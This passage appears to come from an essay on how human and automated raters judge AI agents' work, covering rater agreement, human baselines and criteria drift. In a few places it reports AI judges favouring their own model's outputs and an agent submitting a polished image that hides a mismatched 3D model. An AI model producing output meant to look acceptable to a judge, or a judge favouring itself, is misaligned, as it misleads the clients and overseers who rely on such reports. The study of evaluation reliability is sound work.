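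In either case, for each deliverable the majority accepted, there were about four or five that only one rater in three would have accepted. With a single rater, the acceptance rate would have been 3.4 to 4.6%, about 1.9 to 2.6 times the 1.75% from majority voting. A rater who rejected everything unread would have agreed with a real rater 95 to 97% of the time, more often than the real raters agreed with each other. These estimates ignore the audit that followed the votes. If the audit overturned many acceptances, the raters' own acceptance rate and kappa were higher than estimated here.

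The audit covered every acceptance. To check the rejections, two of the paper's authors re-judged a random sample of 50 projects. They found no wrong rejections and concluded with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5.8%. That limit is more than twice the best agent's acceptance rate of 2.5%. If 5.8% of that agent's rejected projects were acceptable, its true rate would be about 8%.

The same raters also compared pairs of AI deliverables and judged which was closer to acceptable or whether both were equally close. The raters agreed on 56.9% of these three-way choices, compared with the 33% expected from random answers. Chance-corrected agreement is about 0.36, which matches the most favourable estimate for the accept-or-reject verdicts, although the raw agreement rate is far lower than for those verdicts.

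Mazeika and colleagues expect raters to agree less as agents' work becomes more complex. But reliability, as measured by kappa, could improve even as the agreement rate falls, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. At Fable 5's acceptance rate, raters would agree about 73% of the time by chance, so an agreement rate of only 85% would give a kappa of 0.44.

### Choosing between research proposals

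Proposals for AI safety research are harder to judge, because some concern risks from AI systems that do not exist yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) built a benchmark to test whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals. To get labels, they first had to find out how much researchers agree.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety and assigned four to each question. The researchers first worked alone, spending about six minutes on each proposal and scoring it from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (something a full-time safety researcher might propose). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about 12 minutes per question.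 Afterwards, the researchers revised their scores individually and did not have to agree.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preference with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had scored the same proposals but had not heard the discussion. One partner persuading the other therefore could not raise the measured agreement, which makes this a better test than the rise in agreement within ICLR's discussions. With ties excluded, chance agreement is 50%.

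| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement only among strongly confident judgments, and that increase, from 59 to 68%, is only about one standard error. After discussion, 30 of the 58 strongly confident comparisons came from one researcher, whose agreement rate was only two points higher than for all of their judgments before discussion. When Baig and colleagues instead averaged the two partners' pre-discussion scores, agreement was 57%. This suggests that talking did more than pool two opinions, though the samples are too small to be sure.

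A pair of proposals qualified for the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. This left 166 pairs, with one proposal appearing in 40 of them. Capping each proposal at ten appearances reduced the set to 92.

Most of these pairs combine proposals written for different questions, so often no held-out rater had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one held-out score at random for each proposal and checked whether the proposal labelled as better had the higher score. It did 77% of the time, across the 85 pairs where a comparison was possible. The more usual measure, which uses only held-out raters who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. The 77% may be slightly low because it compares scores from people who use the scale differently.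 It also depends on which pairs the cap removed. When the main step of the capping was done with random choices, agreement ranged from 70 to 82%. Without the four most frequent proposals, it is about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

| Judgment | Agreement | Chance agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: model's or professional's work | 70.8% | at least 50% | at most 0.42 |
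| Remote Labor Index: accept or reject | 94.4% | 91 to 93% | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Remote Labor Index: which agent came closer | 56.9% | about 33% | about 0.36 |
| TASTE: all judgments before discussion | 53% | 50% | 0.06 |
| TASTE: strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 50% | 0.36 |
| TASTE: the benchmark's 92 pairs | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |

When corrected for chance, the freelance raters' 94% agreement is no better than the other results and may be worse than most of them. Only the filtered TASTE pairs show clearly higher chance-corrected agreement than the NeurIPS committees, which scored 0.31 to 0.35.

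### What filtering removes

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 5%, it was unclear how far the proposals answered the question. Together these causes account for 37% of the disagreements, and a conversation can often clear them up.

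Another 23% of the disagreements arose because the researchers had different expectations, for instance about whether a technique would work beyond the original experiment. Evidence could settle some of these disputes, but not within 12 minutes. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, feasibility and originality differently. For example, one researcher favoured a study of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) leave detectable traces because it was a simple first step, but her partner thought it lacked novelty. They left the disagreement unresolved, and their rankings hardly changed. The remaining 19% had other causes.

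The medium-confidence judgments suggest that the filters do more than remove mistakes, and that the 77% agreement wouldn't hold for the discarded pairs even if researchers had read them properly. Researchers had discussed the medium-confidence proposals under the same procedure, yet held-out raters agreed with their judgments only 42% of the time. The filters select pairs on which a researcher was sure and saw a large difference. Four researchers comparing three proposals on each of 45 questions make 540 comparisons within questions, and the benchmark contains 18 of them. Someone choosing which of several decent proposals to fund would mostly face pairs like the other 522.

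Baig and colleagues had a good reason to filter for cases where people agree. Human judgment has to serve as ground truth on tasks like this, and where people disagree, it is unclear what the ground truth should be. The filter selects pairs by the labeller's confidence and scores and ignores what the held-out raters preferred, so it does not guarantee agreement. However, they tested their thresholds on the same data, which may make the 77% slightly optimistic.

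Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones in a separate collection, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time. Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise. Verdicts unrelated to quality would produce a 50% win rate even if one side's proposals were much better. Disagreement among GDPval's graders would also pull win rates towards 50%, though less strongly, which makes "approaching parity" easier to reach.

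### What a score of 60% means

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs of proposals. Fable 5 agreed with the labels most often, in 60% of pairs, and the lowest score was 41%. Baig and colleagues describe 77% as the accuracy of experienced researchers, but that figure and the models' scores measure agreement with labels that may be wrong.

Suppose that each pair has a correct answer, that two raters are equally likely to find it, and that their errors are independent. If each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

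p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

This gives p of about 0.87, so each rater is right about 87% of the time. A model that is right with probability m, also with independent errors, matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.87m + 0.13(1 − m) = 0.60

This gives m of about 0.64. The gap between the model and a researcher is then 23 points in accuracy, compared with 17 points in agreement.

The labels are probably more accurate than the held-out scores, because they come from strongly confident researchers, while the held-out scores come from researchers with any level of confidence. The model's accuracy would be 60% if the labels were perfect, and about 69% if the held-out raters were perfect and the labels were wrong 23% of the time. The small sample matters more than this difference between raters. The model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so its estimated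 accuracy ranges from 50 to 77%.

Shared errors would undermine this calculation. The ten researchers came from a fellowship programme and a research centre in the same field, so they may well share tastes. Suppose a shared taste points to the wrong proposal in 20% of pairs, and each researcher follows it 87% of the time, whether or not it is right. They would still agree 77% of the time, but each would be right only about 72% of the time. A model that scored 60% without sharing the taste could be right about 73% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers. If it did share the taste, it would be right about 58% of the time, and agreement data cannot show which case holds.

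Some of the models' low scores come from judging by different criteria than the researchers. Both were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often failed to do so. Fable 5 matched only 31% of labels when both proposals answered the same question and the model could see it, compared with 69% when the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall choices closely followed their own importance ratings and had almost no relation to their novelty ratings. The researchers' labels showed the opposite pattern, correlating at 0.36 to 0.51 with the models' novelty ratings and at no more than 0.23 with the models' importance ratings. Whether the models should have given novelty more weight depends on what the proposals are for.

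Models released after Fable 5 did no better in the same test. Kimi K3 came close with 59%, but Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. On 92 pairs, random guessing scores between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so a score slightly under 50% could easily be due to chance. A score well under 40% would indicate that the model's preferences systematically oppose the researchers', as Fable 5's appear to when it sees the shared question. The models also answered alone, whereas the researchers reached 77% after discussing each proposal with a partner. Before discussion, the researchers' agreement was close to chance.

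### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

A model's score can exceed the rate at which humans agree with each other. If raters' errors are independent, a judge who was always right would match 87% of the TASTE labels, ten points above the human agreement rate. The perfect judge scores higher because it disagrees with a label only when that label is wrong, while an error by either of two human raters can make them disagree.

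With the shared taste described above, the perfect judge would match only 72% of labels and appear worse than the researchers. A model that always followed the taste would match 87% of labels but be right on only 80% of pairs. Scoring above or below human agreement therefore does not prove that a judge is better or worse than the researchers. Establishing that takes evidence from outside the panel. For the merged speed fixes described earlier, the evidence came from timing the programs. A judge who did so would have correctly disagreed with the maintainers on 12 of the 30 re-run fixes.

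Human agreement is still a sensible target for a model meant to stand in for another rater from the same group. Baig and colleagues suggest such a use, in which a model that predicts researchers' preferences could replace some of their feedback. If the model matched the labels as often as a held-out researcher did, swapping it in would leave the agreement rate about the same, but this would not show whether the proposals it favoured led to better research.

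### Automated judges checked against human labels

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers build AI models to judge work in their place and check these automated judges against human labels. Patwardhan and colleagues built one for GDPval, based on GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the graders agreed with each other. If we set ties aside and assume independent errors, the graders are right about 82% of the time and the judge about 74%, a gap of about eight points. The judge also agreed with humans less often on the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. This kind of error can change which model scores higher, and judging more tasks would not remove it.

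Agreement with past labels may not carry over to new agents either. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The developers calibrated it by adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about 3% of four older agents' projects, in line with the human rate of 3.3%. When they tried it on newer agents, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where humans had accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where humans had accepted 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it could still help track relative progress.

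The Center for AI Safety attributes the inflated rates to the judge's poor command of professional software. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom with a crude 3D model that did not match it. Detecting the fake requires opening and inspecting the 3D file. The newer agents' setup may have added to the problem, because it included an AI critic that sent work back for revision until the critic approved it. This would tend to remove only the faults an AI judge would notice.

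In this case human raters caught what the judge missed. When the raters are wrong, checking a judge against their labels rewards it for making the same mistake. Suppose the raters had also failed to open the 3D file in their 11 minutes. A judge that opened it and rejected the project would be scored as wrong, and a developer tuning the judge to the labels would make it more lenient. The tuned judge would repeat the raters' oversight on every new project, and no human would be checking its decisions.

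A single agreement figure can also hide which errors a judge makes. In Im's study of customer-service agents, a simple rule checked only whether a task called for a database change and whether the agent had made one. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, including the 6 that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, yet its overall agreement with the human labels did not differ significantly from the model's. When Im gave GPT-5.6 Sol the policy document, the model caught all 11 but also marked as failures most of the conversations that the agents had handled correctly.

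## Judging human work under the same conditions

The models' TASTE scores can be interpreted only because Baig and colleagues also estimated how often researchers agree with the same labels. Acceptance rates need a human comparison too. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, the agent may be doing half as well as a developer or just as well, depending on the human baseline, which is the rate at which the same maintainers would accept developers' patches under the same conditions. Leaving out this baseline amounts to assuming that competent human work would score close to 100%. The NeurIPS experiments give good reason to doubt this, since a second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

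A baseline also guards against the luck of drawing a strict or lenient rater. Suppose an average rater accepts 34% of an agent's work and 68% of comparable human work, and that raters differ in generosity as much as the NeurIPS reviewers of 2014 did. Under the normal model used earlier, a rater one standard deviation harsher would accept about 24% of the agent's work, and one as much more generous would accept about 46%. The same two raters would accept 56% and 78% of the human work. The agent's rate swings by 22 points from one rater to the other, but it stays 32 to 34 points below the human rate. (The distance is less steady when either rate is close to 0 or 100%.)

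### Four kinds of comparison

The difficulty is deciding which human work is comparable. The easiest to find is work that somebody has already accepted, such as the thousands of merged patches in open-source projects or the reports that a consultancy's clients have paid for. An evaluator who mixes some of this work with the agent's output and sends it back through review learns how often raters reject work that was once accepted. However, this sample overstates the quality of human work because it excludes anything that was rejected the first time.

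To compare an agent with people, an evaluator has to give people the same tasks with the same files, the same deadline, a single submission and nobody to answer questions. This costs much more, because the evaluator must pay for the human work as well as the judging. It can also underestimate people, who do much of their best work by asking what the client meant and revising after criticism. The evaluator can instead give the agent a reviewer's comments and let it try again, which is closer to how people normally work.

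How well an agent appears to perform also depends on whose work it is compared with. An agent that falls short of a leading specialist may still do better than the person a client would have hired. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so a paper good enough to be accepted is already better than the typical human attempt. The same agent would therefore compare much more favorably with typical submissions than with accepted ones.

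Evaluators can use deliberately bad control items to check the raters, but not to measure human ability. A rater who accepts everything will accept all the good human work, so only items with planted faults can reveal the problem. If raters accept 10% of patches that contain a known bug, an agent with an acceptance rate of 12% may have produced almost nothing acceptable.

The evaluations described so far mostly use professionals' work as the standard without testing it. Raters for the Remote Labor Index were not asked whether they would accept the professional's deliverable, so the human acceptance rate is 100% by construction. If blind raters would have rejected a fifth of those human deliverables, the fair comparison for an agent's acceptance rate would be 80%. That would change little for the best agent's original 2.5%, but it would start to matter at Fable 5's 15.8%. GDPval's graders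 do rank both deliverables blind, but they record which one they prefer, not whether they would accept either.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about how models compare with people, including claims of "super-human" performance. The paper recommends ways to design, run and report a baseline, and provides a checklist for evaluators. Such a checklist is useful largely because reporting who did the human work, and under what limits, lets readers tell which of the comparisons above an evaluator has made.

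### Patches that projects had already merged

In its maintainer study of March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took its baseline from work that had already been accepted. The study started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An automatic grader tests each patch an agent writes for these issues, and METR wanted to know how many of the passing patches a maintainer would accept.

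METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Their three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automatic grader had passed 265 of these patches and failed the other 31. METR counted all other failed patches as rejected without review, and used these 31 to check whether that was fair. They covered 27 issues, and the grader had failed a valid patch on only one. METR did not pick the 31 at random, but the result suggests that rejecting failed patches without review did little harm.

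METR mixed 47 human-written patches in with the agents' patches. These were a random half of the human patches that had originally resolved the 95 issues, and all 47 had been merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They reviewed on GitHub as they normally would, with two exceptions. The projects' automatic checks could not run on old snapshots of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them not to insist on new tests, since nobody had prompted the agents to write any. Maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason for any refusal, and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how close the patch was to being mergeable.

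They accepted 32 of the 47 human patches, the 68% mentioned earlier. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% scores 50% on the adjusted scale. On that scale, the maintainers' rate was on average 24.2 points below the automatic grader's. Without the adjustment it was 34.9 points below. The two figures are enough to recover the averages behind them. If G is the grader's average pass rate and M the maintainers' average acceptance rate,

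G − M = 34.9

G − M/0.68 = 24.2

so G is about 58% and M about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. In other words, out of every 100 issues the models' patches passed the tests on 58, and maintainers would have merged 23. The other ten points or so are METR's allowance for good patches that the maintainers refused.

METR also asked whether the two measures were diverging as models improved. The adjusted maintainers' rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. METR treats this as weak evidence of divergence, and its robustness checks support that reading.

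| Version of the analysis | Average gap, in points (standard error) | How much slower the maintainers' rate rose, in points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
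| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row. The trend nearly disappears among the leading models, and in scikit-learn it runs the other way.

Even in the pooled trend, which rate rose faster depends on the scale. By the same algebra, the grader's rate rose about 28 points a year and the maintainers' unadjusted rate about 13. Relative to its own average, however, the maintainers' rate rose slightly faster, by 55% of that average a year compared with 49% for the grader's. Dividing by a human baseline can't change this comparison, because it scales the rise and the average equally. The models improved by both measures, and five models are too few to show that either measure lagged the other.

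### What the 68% measures

METR warns against reading 68% as the rate at which maintainers accept human work, or concluding that an agent with an adjusted score of 100% has caught up with human developers. The agents had one attempt each, while human developers mostly revise their patches in response to feedback. The study therefore compares the agents' first drafts with 47 finished human patches, and an agent whose first drafts did as well as those patches would be ahead of human developers. In the data on Claude Code described earlier, maintainers accepted only about 46% of pull requests exactly as submitted. Those pull requests came from other projects and other developers, but they suggest how much revision can separate a first draft from a merged patch.

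Other features of the study could have raised or lowered the 68%. The human patches are now part of the projects' code, so a maintainer might have recognised one and approved it for that reason. Other factors could have led maintainers to reject more patches: they worked without their usual automatic checks, the issues were sometimes years old, and a project's standards may have risen since it merged the patch. METR did not measure any of these effects, so it is unclear whether 68% overestimates or underestimates how often maintainers accept good work.

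It is also a one-sided test of consistency, because every human patch had already been accepted and a second review could only confirm or reverse that decision. METR did not resubmit patches that the projects had rejected, so we cannot calculate an overall agreement rate or kappa, or tell how often a maintainer would accept a patch that a colleague had rejected. No patch received two reviews within the study either. METR randomly split the scikit-learn patches between that project's two maintainers. A reversal could therefore mean that maintainers differ from each other, or that the same maintainer would decide differently on another day.

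The progress ratings show that many of the reversals were close calls. The human patches averaged about 90% progress, and roughly 85% of them scored 80% or more. Since maintainers accepted only 68%, they refused at least 17% of the human patches despite high progress ratings, and these make up more than half of all refusals. METR takes this as a sign that maintainers' tastes have some influence on whether a nearly finished patch is merged. But taste doesn't account for the whole gap between the grader and maintainers on the agents' patches. If every patch with a progress rating above 80% counts as a pass, the unadjusted gap narrows from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Dividing the resulting maintainer pass rate by the 85% of human patches that reached the same mark leaves a gap of about 18 points.

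The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54 to 80%. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. A model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time could have an adjusted score between 43 and 63%, and the average gap of 24.2 points could be as small as 15 or as large as 29. The gap would disappear only if the true baseline were about 40%, well below the interval. The finding that tests overstate what maintainers would merge therefore holds, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

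Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers reject good patches by agents as often as good patches by people, and that they never accept a bad patch. METR planted no faulty patches to test the second assumption. If maintainers did accept some bad patches, the adjusted scores are too high, and correcting them also requires the false acceptance rate.

The 31 patches that had failed the grader come closest to such a test. METR read the one exception among the 27 issues as a mistake by the grader, but someone who trusted the tests more than the maintainers would read it as a false acceptance. Planted faults avoid this ambiguity because the evaluator knows what is wrong with the patch before anyone reviews it.

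### Research judged by people who knew the question

Finding human work to compare with an agent's is far harder in research. A merged patch takes minutes or hours to review again, but few people can judge a new research paper in depth, and those who can have often worked on the same problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this overlap to their advantage. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

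They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and the open web. It did all the engineering, including a literature review and hundreds of experiments. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "Reject" and a "Strong Reject", with confidence of 4 and 5 out of 5. The persona paper did best on originality, with 3 out of 4.

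The reviewers had no human-written paper for comparison, and they knew that an AI had written the papers they judged. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced their scores, as could a preference for the approach they had taken in their own work. The reviewers were also among the study's co-authors, and a member of the team that ran it had co-written the paper on tabular data. None of this shows that the scores are unfair, but there is no way to know how the same reviewers would have scored a rival group of human researchers who spent six days on the same question.

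We can learn almost nothing about the agents from the mere fact that both papers were rejected. At a conference that accepts a quarter of submissions, two human papers chosen at random would both be rejected 56% of the time. Two rejections would be surprising only if an agent were much better than the average author, so the case against the agents has to be based on how bad the papers were.

Kirgis and colleagues call the rejections unambiguous, and they have published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work. The reviews do identify faults that no human baseline could excuse. After testing a few signals inside the model without success, the agent concluded that no useful signal existed, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which alone would have ruled them out at NeurIPS. The persona paper also cited 16 works, compared with 52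 in the human paper on the same question, and its main text had no figures, compared with 15. These counts are poor measures of quality, but they don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

So bias is unlikely to have lowered acceptable papers to scores of 2 and 1. The papers fell short of the standard of a top conference, and a blind reviewer would very probably have agreed. But they may not have fallen short of what people would have produced under the same conditions. The original authors spent much longer on their papers and used far more computing power. A capable doctoral student given six days might also test an idea on a small dataset, see it fail, and write up the failure.

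Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same weaknesses, since neither agent spent even half of its budget for model usage and the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments, not the number. That is plausible for these agents, but only a test with people would show what a person could do in six days. Two or three researchers from outside the original teams could work on the same questions under the same deadline, and the original authors could review all the papers without names. The reviewers might still recognize the agents' papers by their prose, which both reviewers found dense or hard to follow.

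Such a test would also have to give people the help the agents received. When the agents turned in drafts that they themselves rated as weak rejections, the team extended the deadline by a day. It later asked for a rewrite because the papers were unreadable. The team had also made two earlier runs on the same questions with the model's reasoning switched off, but judged the results too weak to send to the authors. Being able to discard a first attempt and get advice on writing would make the task easier for a human group too.

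The study shows most clearly why an evaluation needs to include some work that deserves acceptance. The agents could ask an AI reviewer to assess their drafts. Over fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. Kirgis and colleagues point out that because both papers were rejected, the results don't show whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

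The team could have used the original authors' papers, which addressed the same questions, as controls. Running them through the same AI reviewer would have shown whether it could ever recommend acceptance. Another tool the agents used, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human reviewers later rejected, and the agents gave its praise too much weight. Testing both tools on good and bad papers would have let the team measure how strict the first was and how lenient the second was.

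### When evaluators rate evaluations

METR's own researchers have since acted as raters. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The raters were judging the kind of work they do themselves, much as maintainers do when they judge patches.

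Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the result in two ways that give quite different impressions. It reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which suggests an acceptance rate of zero. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, which suggests that some models have just begun to pass.

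Both statements could be true if the bar for a design is lower than "useful", such as being coherent enough to discuss. They could also describe different models, or one could be a verdict on individual designs and the other a summary of many. Without the exact question the staff answered, the result can support either conclusion.

A human comparison would help here more than a finer scale. Researchers have plenty of ideas for evaluations that their colleagues talk them out of. If METR's staff found one human design in ten useful, a set of ten would contain no useful design 35% of the time, and a model with none in ten might be no worse than METR's own researchers. If they found half of the human designs useful, none in ten would be strong evidence that the model was worse. Newsroom America gives a human comparison for another task, scoring philosophical arguments, on which models fell short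 of people. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also includes a human comparison, because it grades tasks by how long people take to finish them. For the design task, METR could slip colleagues' proposals, written from the same instructions and in the same time, into the set that the staff rate.

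## When the standard changes while the work is being judged

A human baseline is fair only if raters hold human work and agents' work to the same standard. They probably do if they judge both in one shuffled batch. The standard is less likely to be the same when an evaluator compares this year's agent with last year's, because raters judged the two at different times and may have become stricter or more lenient in between. This change in standard, caused by time or by the outputs raters see, is called criteria drift.

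### Telling drift from other changes

Suppose a rater judges 100 outputs in March and accepts 50, then judges the same 100 again in September. The table gives two possible results.

| | Inconsistency alone | Inconsistency and drift |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both times | 40 | 35 |
| Accepts in March, rejects in September | 10 | 15 |
| Rejects in March, accepts in September | 10 | 5 |
| Rejects both times | 40 | 45 |
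| September acceptance rate | 50% | 40% |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An inconsistent rater with a steady standard changes about as many verdicts in one direction as in the other, so the acceptance rate barely changes. When the standard drifts, more verdicts change in one direction. The agreement rate and kappa are identical in the two columns, so an evaluator who checks only those will miss a ten-point fall in the acceptance rate. Detecting drift also requires re-rating work that the rater rejected. METR's 68% baseline covers only patches that the maintainers' projects had already merged, so it can't show whether maintainers had grown stricter.

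Fatigue can also make reversals run mostly in one direction, if raters reject more as they tire. But that effect depends on an item's place in the queue and should disappear after a night's sleep. Shuffling the items keeps it from affecting one agent more than another. A deliberate rule change, such as ICLR's cut from six score levels to four, is dated and written down, so readers can treat the results before and after it separately. Drift is unannounced, and even the raters may not notice it.

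### Criteria that take shape during grading

The term comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria and drafts several checks for each one, as Python code or as instructions to an AI judge. The developer marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

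Nine practitioners who had built on language models each tried the tool for up to 40 minutes. In the default task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence, without extracting hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes dropped the hash sign and listed "Nike" for "#Nike", and was no longer sure what the ban on hashtags should cover. One person twice failed outputs they did not think were bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

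Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22 because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. They conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs. They also doubt that longer sessions would have settled the criteria, since participants were adapting to how this particular model behaved. The sessions were too short to test this, and the study doesn't report how many verdicts changed. The participants were also inventing criteria for a new task, whereas a maintainer with ten years on a project has probably formed most of their criteria already.

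In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for judging answers to three requests in their field, such as advice for someone with Crohn's disease, before seeing any answers. The professionals then read three AI answers to each request and revised or added criteria. Ten lay people who had used such services did the same.

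Before reading the answers, the dietitians wrote criteria about nutrition, such as limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein, but none about layout or plain language. After reading them, they wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about how understandable an answer was and 1.4 about its visual format. Some new criteria addressed mistakes. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Other new criteria required features the answers happened to have, such as a verdict at the start or a bulleted list of foods. Experts, lay people and the AI models that went through the same steps all converged on features like these.

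Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting, meaning that people tailor their criteria too closely to the few examples they have seen. Both seem to have happened. Some of the additions may just reflect a second chance to think, because the researchers had asked participants to refine or add criteria, and no comparison group revised its list without reading answers. Reading the same answers also did not always lead people to agree. One teacher decided that an answer should not explain what the discriminant of a quadratic equation does, while another wanted its implications included.

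Teachers revise their criteria in the same way when they mark. *Gradescope* (2017) presents a marking system with a "dynamically evolving rubric" for each question, which instructors had used on more than 10 million pages of student work. Its developers say the changing rubric makes marking faster and more consistent. Consistency can improve because teachers who find a common error can add it to the rubric and, as Shankar and colleagues point out, regrade the earlier work. EvalGen's users could likewise go back and change their grades. But if an evaluation's verdicts are final, the first 20 items may be judged by a different standard from the last 20.

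### Between one round and the next

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether researchers' standards stay the same over time. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human idea from a recent paper in the rater's field. Participants did not know in advance that the human idea would be the same in both rounds. Between the rounds, the team used the first ratings to tune the system that chose which AI ideas to show.

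The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the human idea, which had not changed, rose by 0.44 points. Subtracting each person's change on the human idea leaves a change of −0.16 points for the AI ideas, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The AI ideas' higher scores therefore give no reason to think the tuning worked.

It is less clear whether the researchers became more lenient. The interval for the 0.44-point rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes no change. The AI ideas provide a second check. On average, 2.78 of the six appeared in both rounds, and those that did not repeat rose by 0.57 points. The overall rise was only 0.29, so the repeated AI ideas must have hardly moved, assuming the overlap was similar from person to person. They were also unchanged items, and they resembled the work under test more closely than the human idea did. Used as the control,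 they suggest little or no drift, and the tuning may have helped after all. One control item per rater is too few to be sure, as Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge when they recommend using several.

Raters can also become stricter between rounds. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an annotator who scored some of the same images twice, six months apart. The two sets of scores agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.54, weighted so that larger differences count more. The researchers looked at examples where the scores differed and concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, though at least one score went up. Because this is only one annotator, the result doesn't show how common such changes are.

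### As models improve

The best measurement of drift across model generations comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt and compare answers from two unnamed models. They can vote for either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad, which is the option closest to a rejection. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

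Voters became less satisfied with both models in a pair over time without changing their minds about which was better. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in a pair won the same share of decisive votes throughout.

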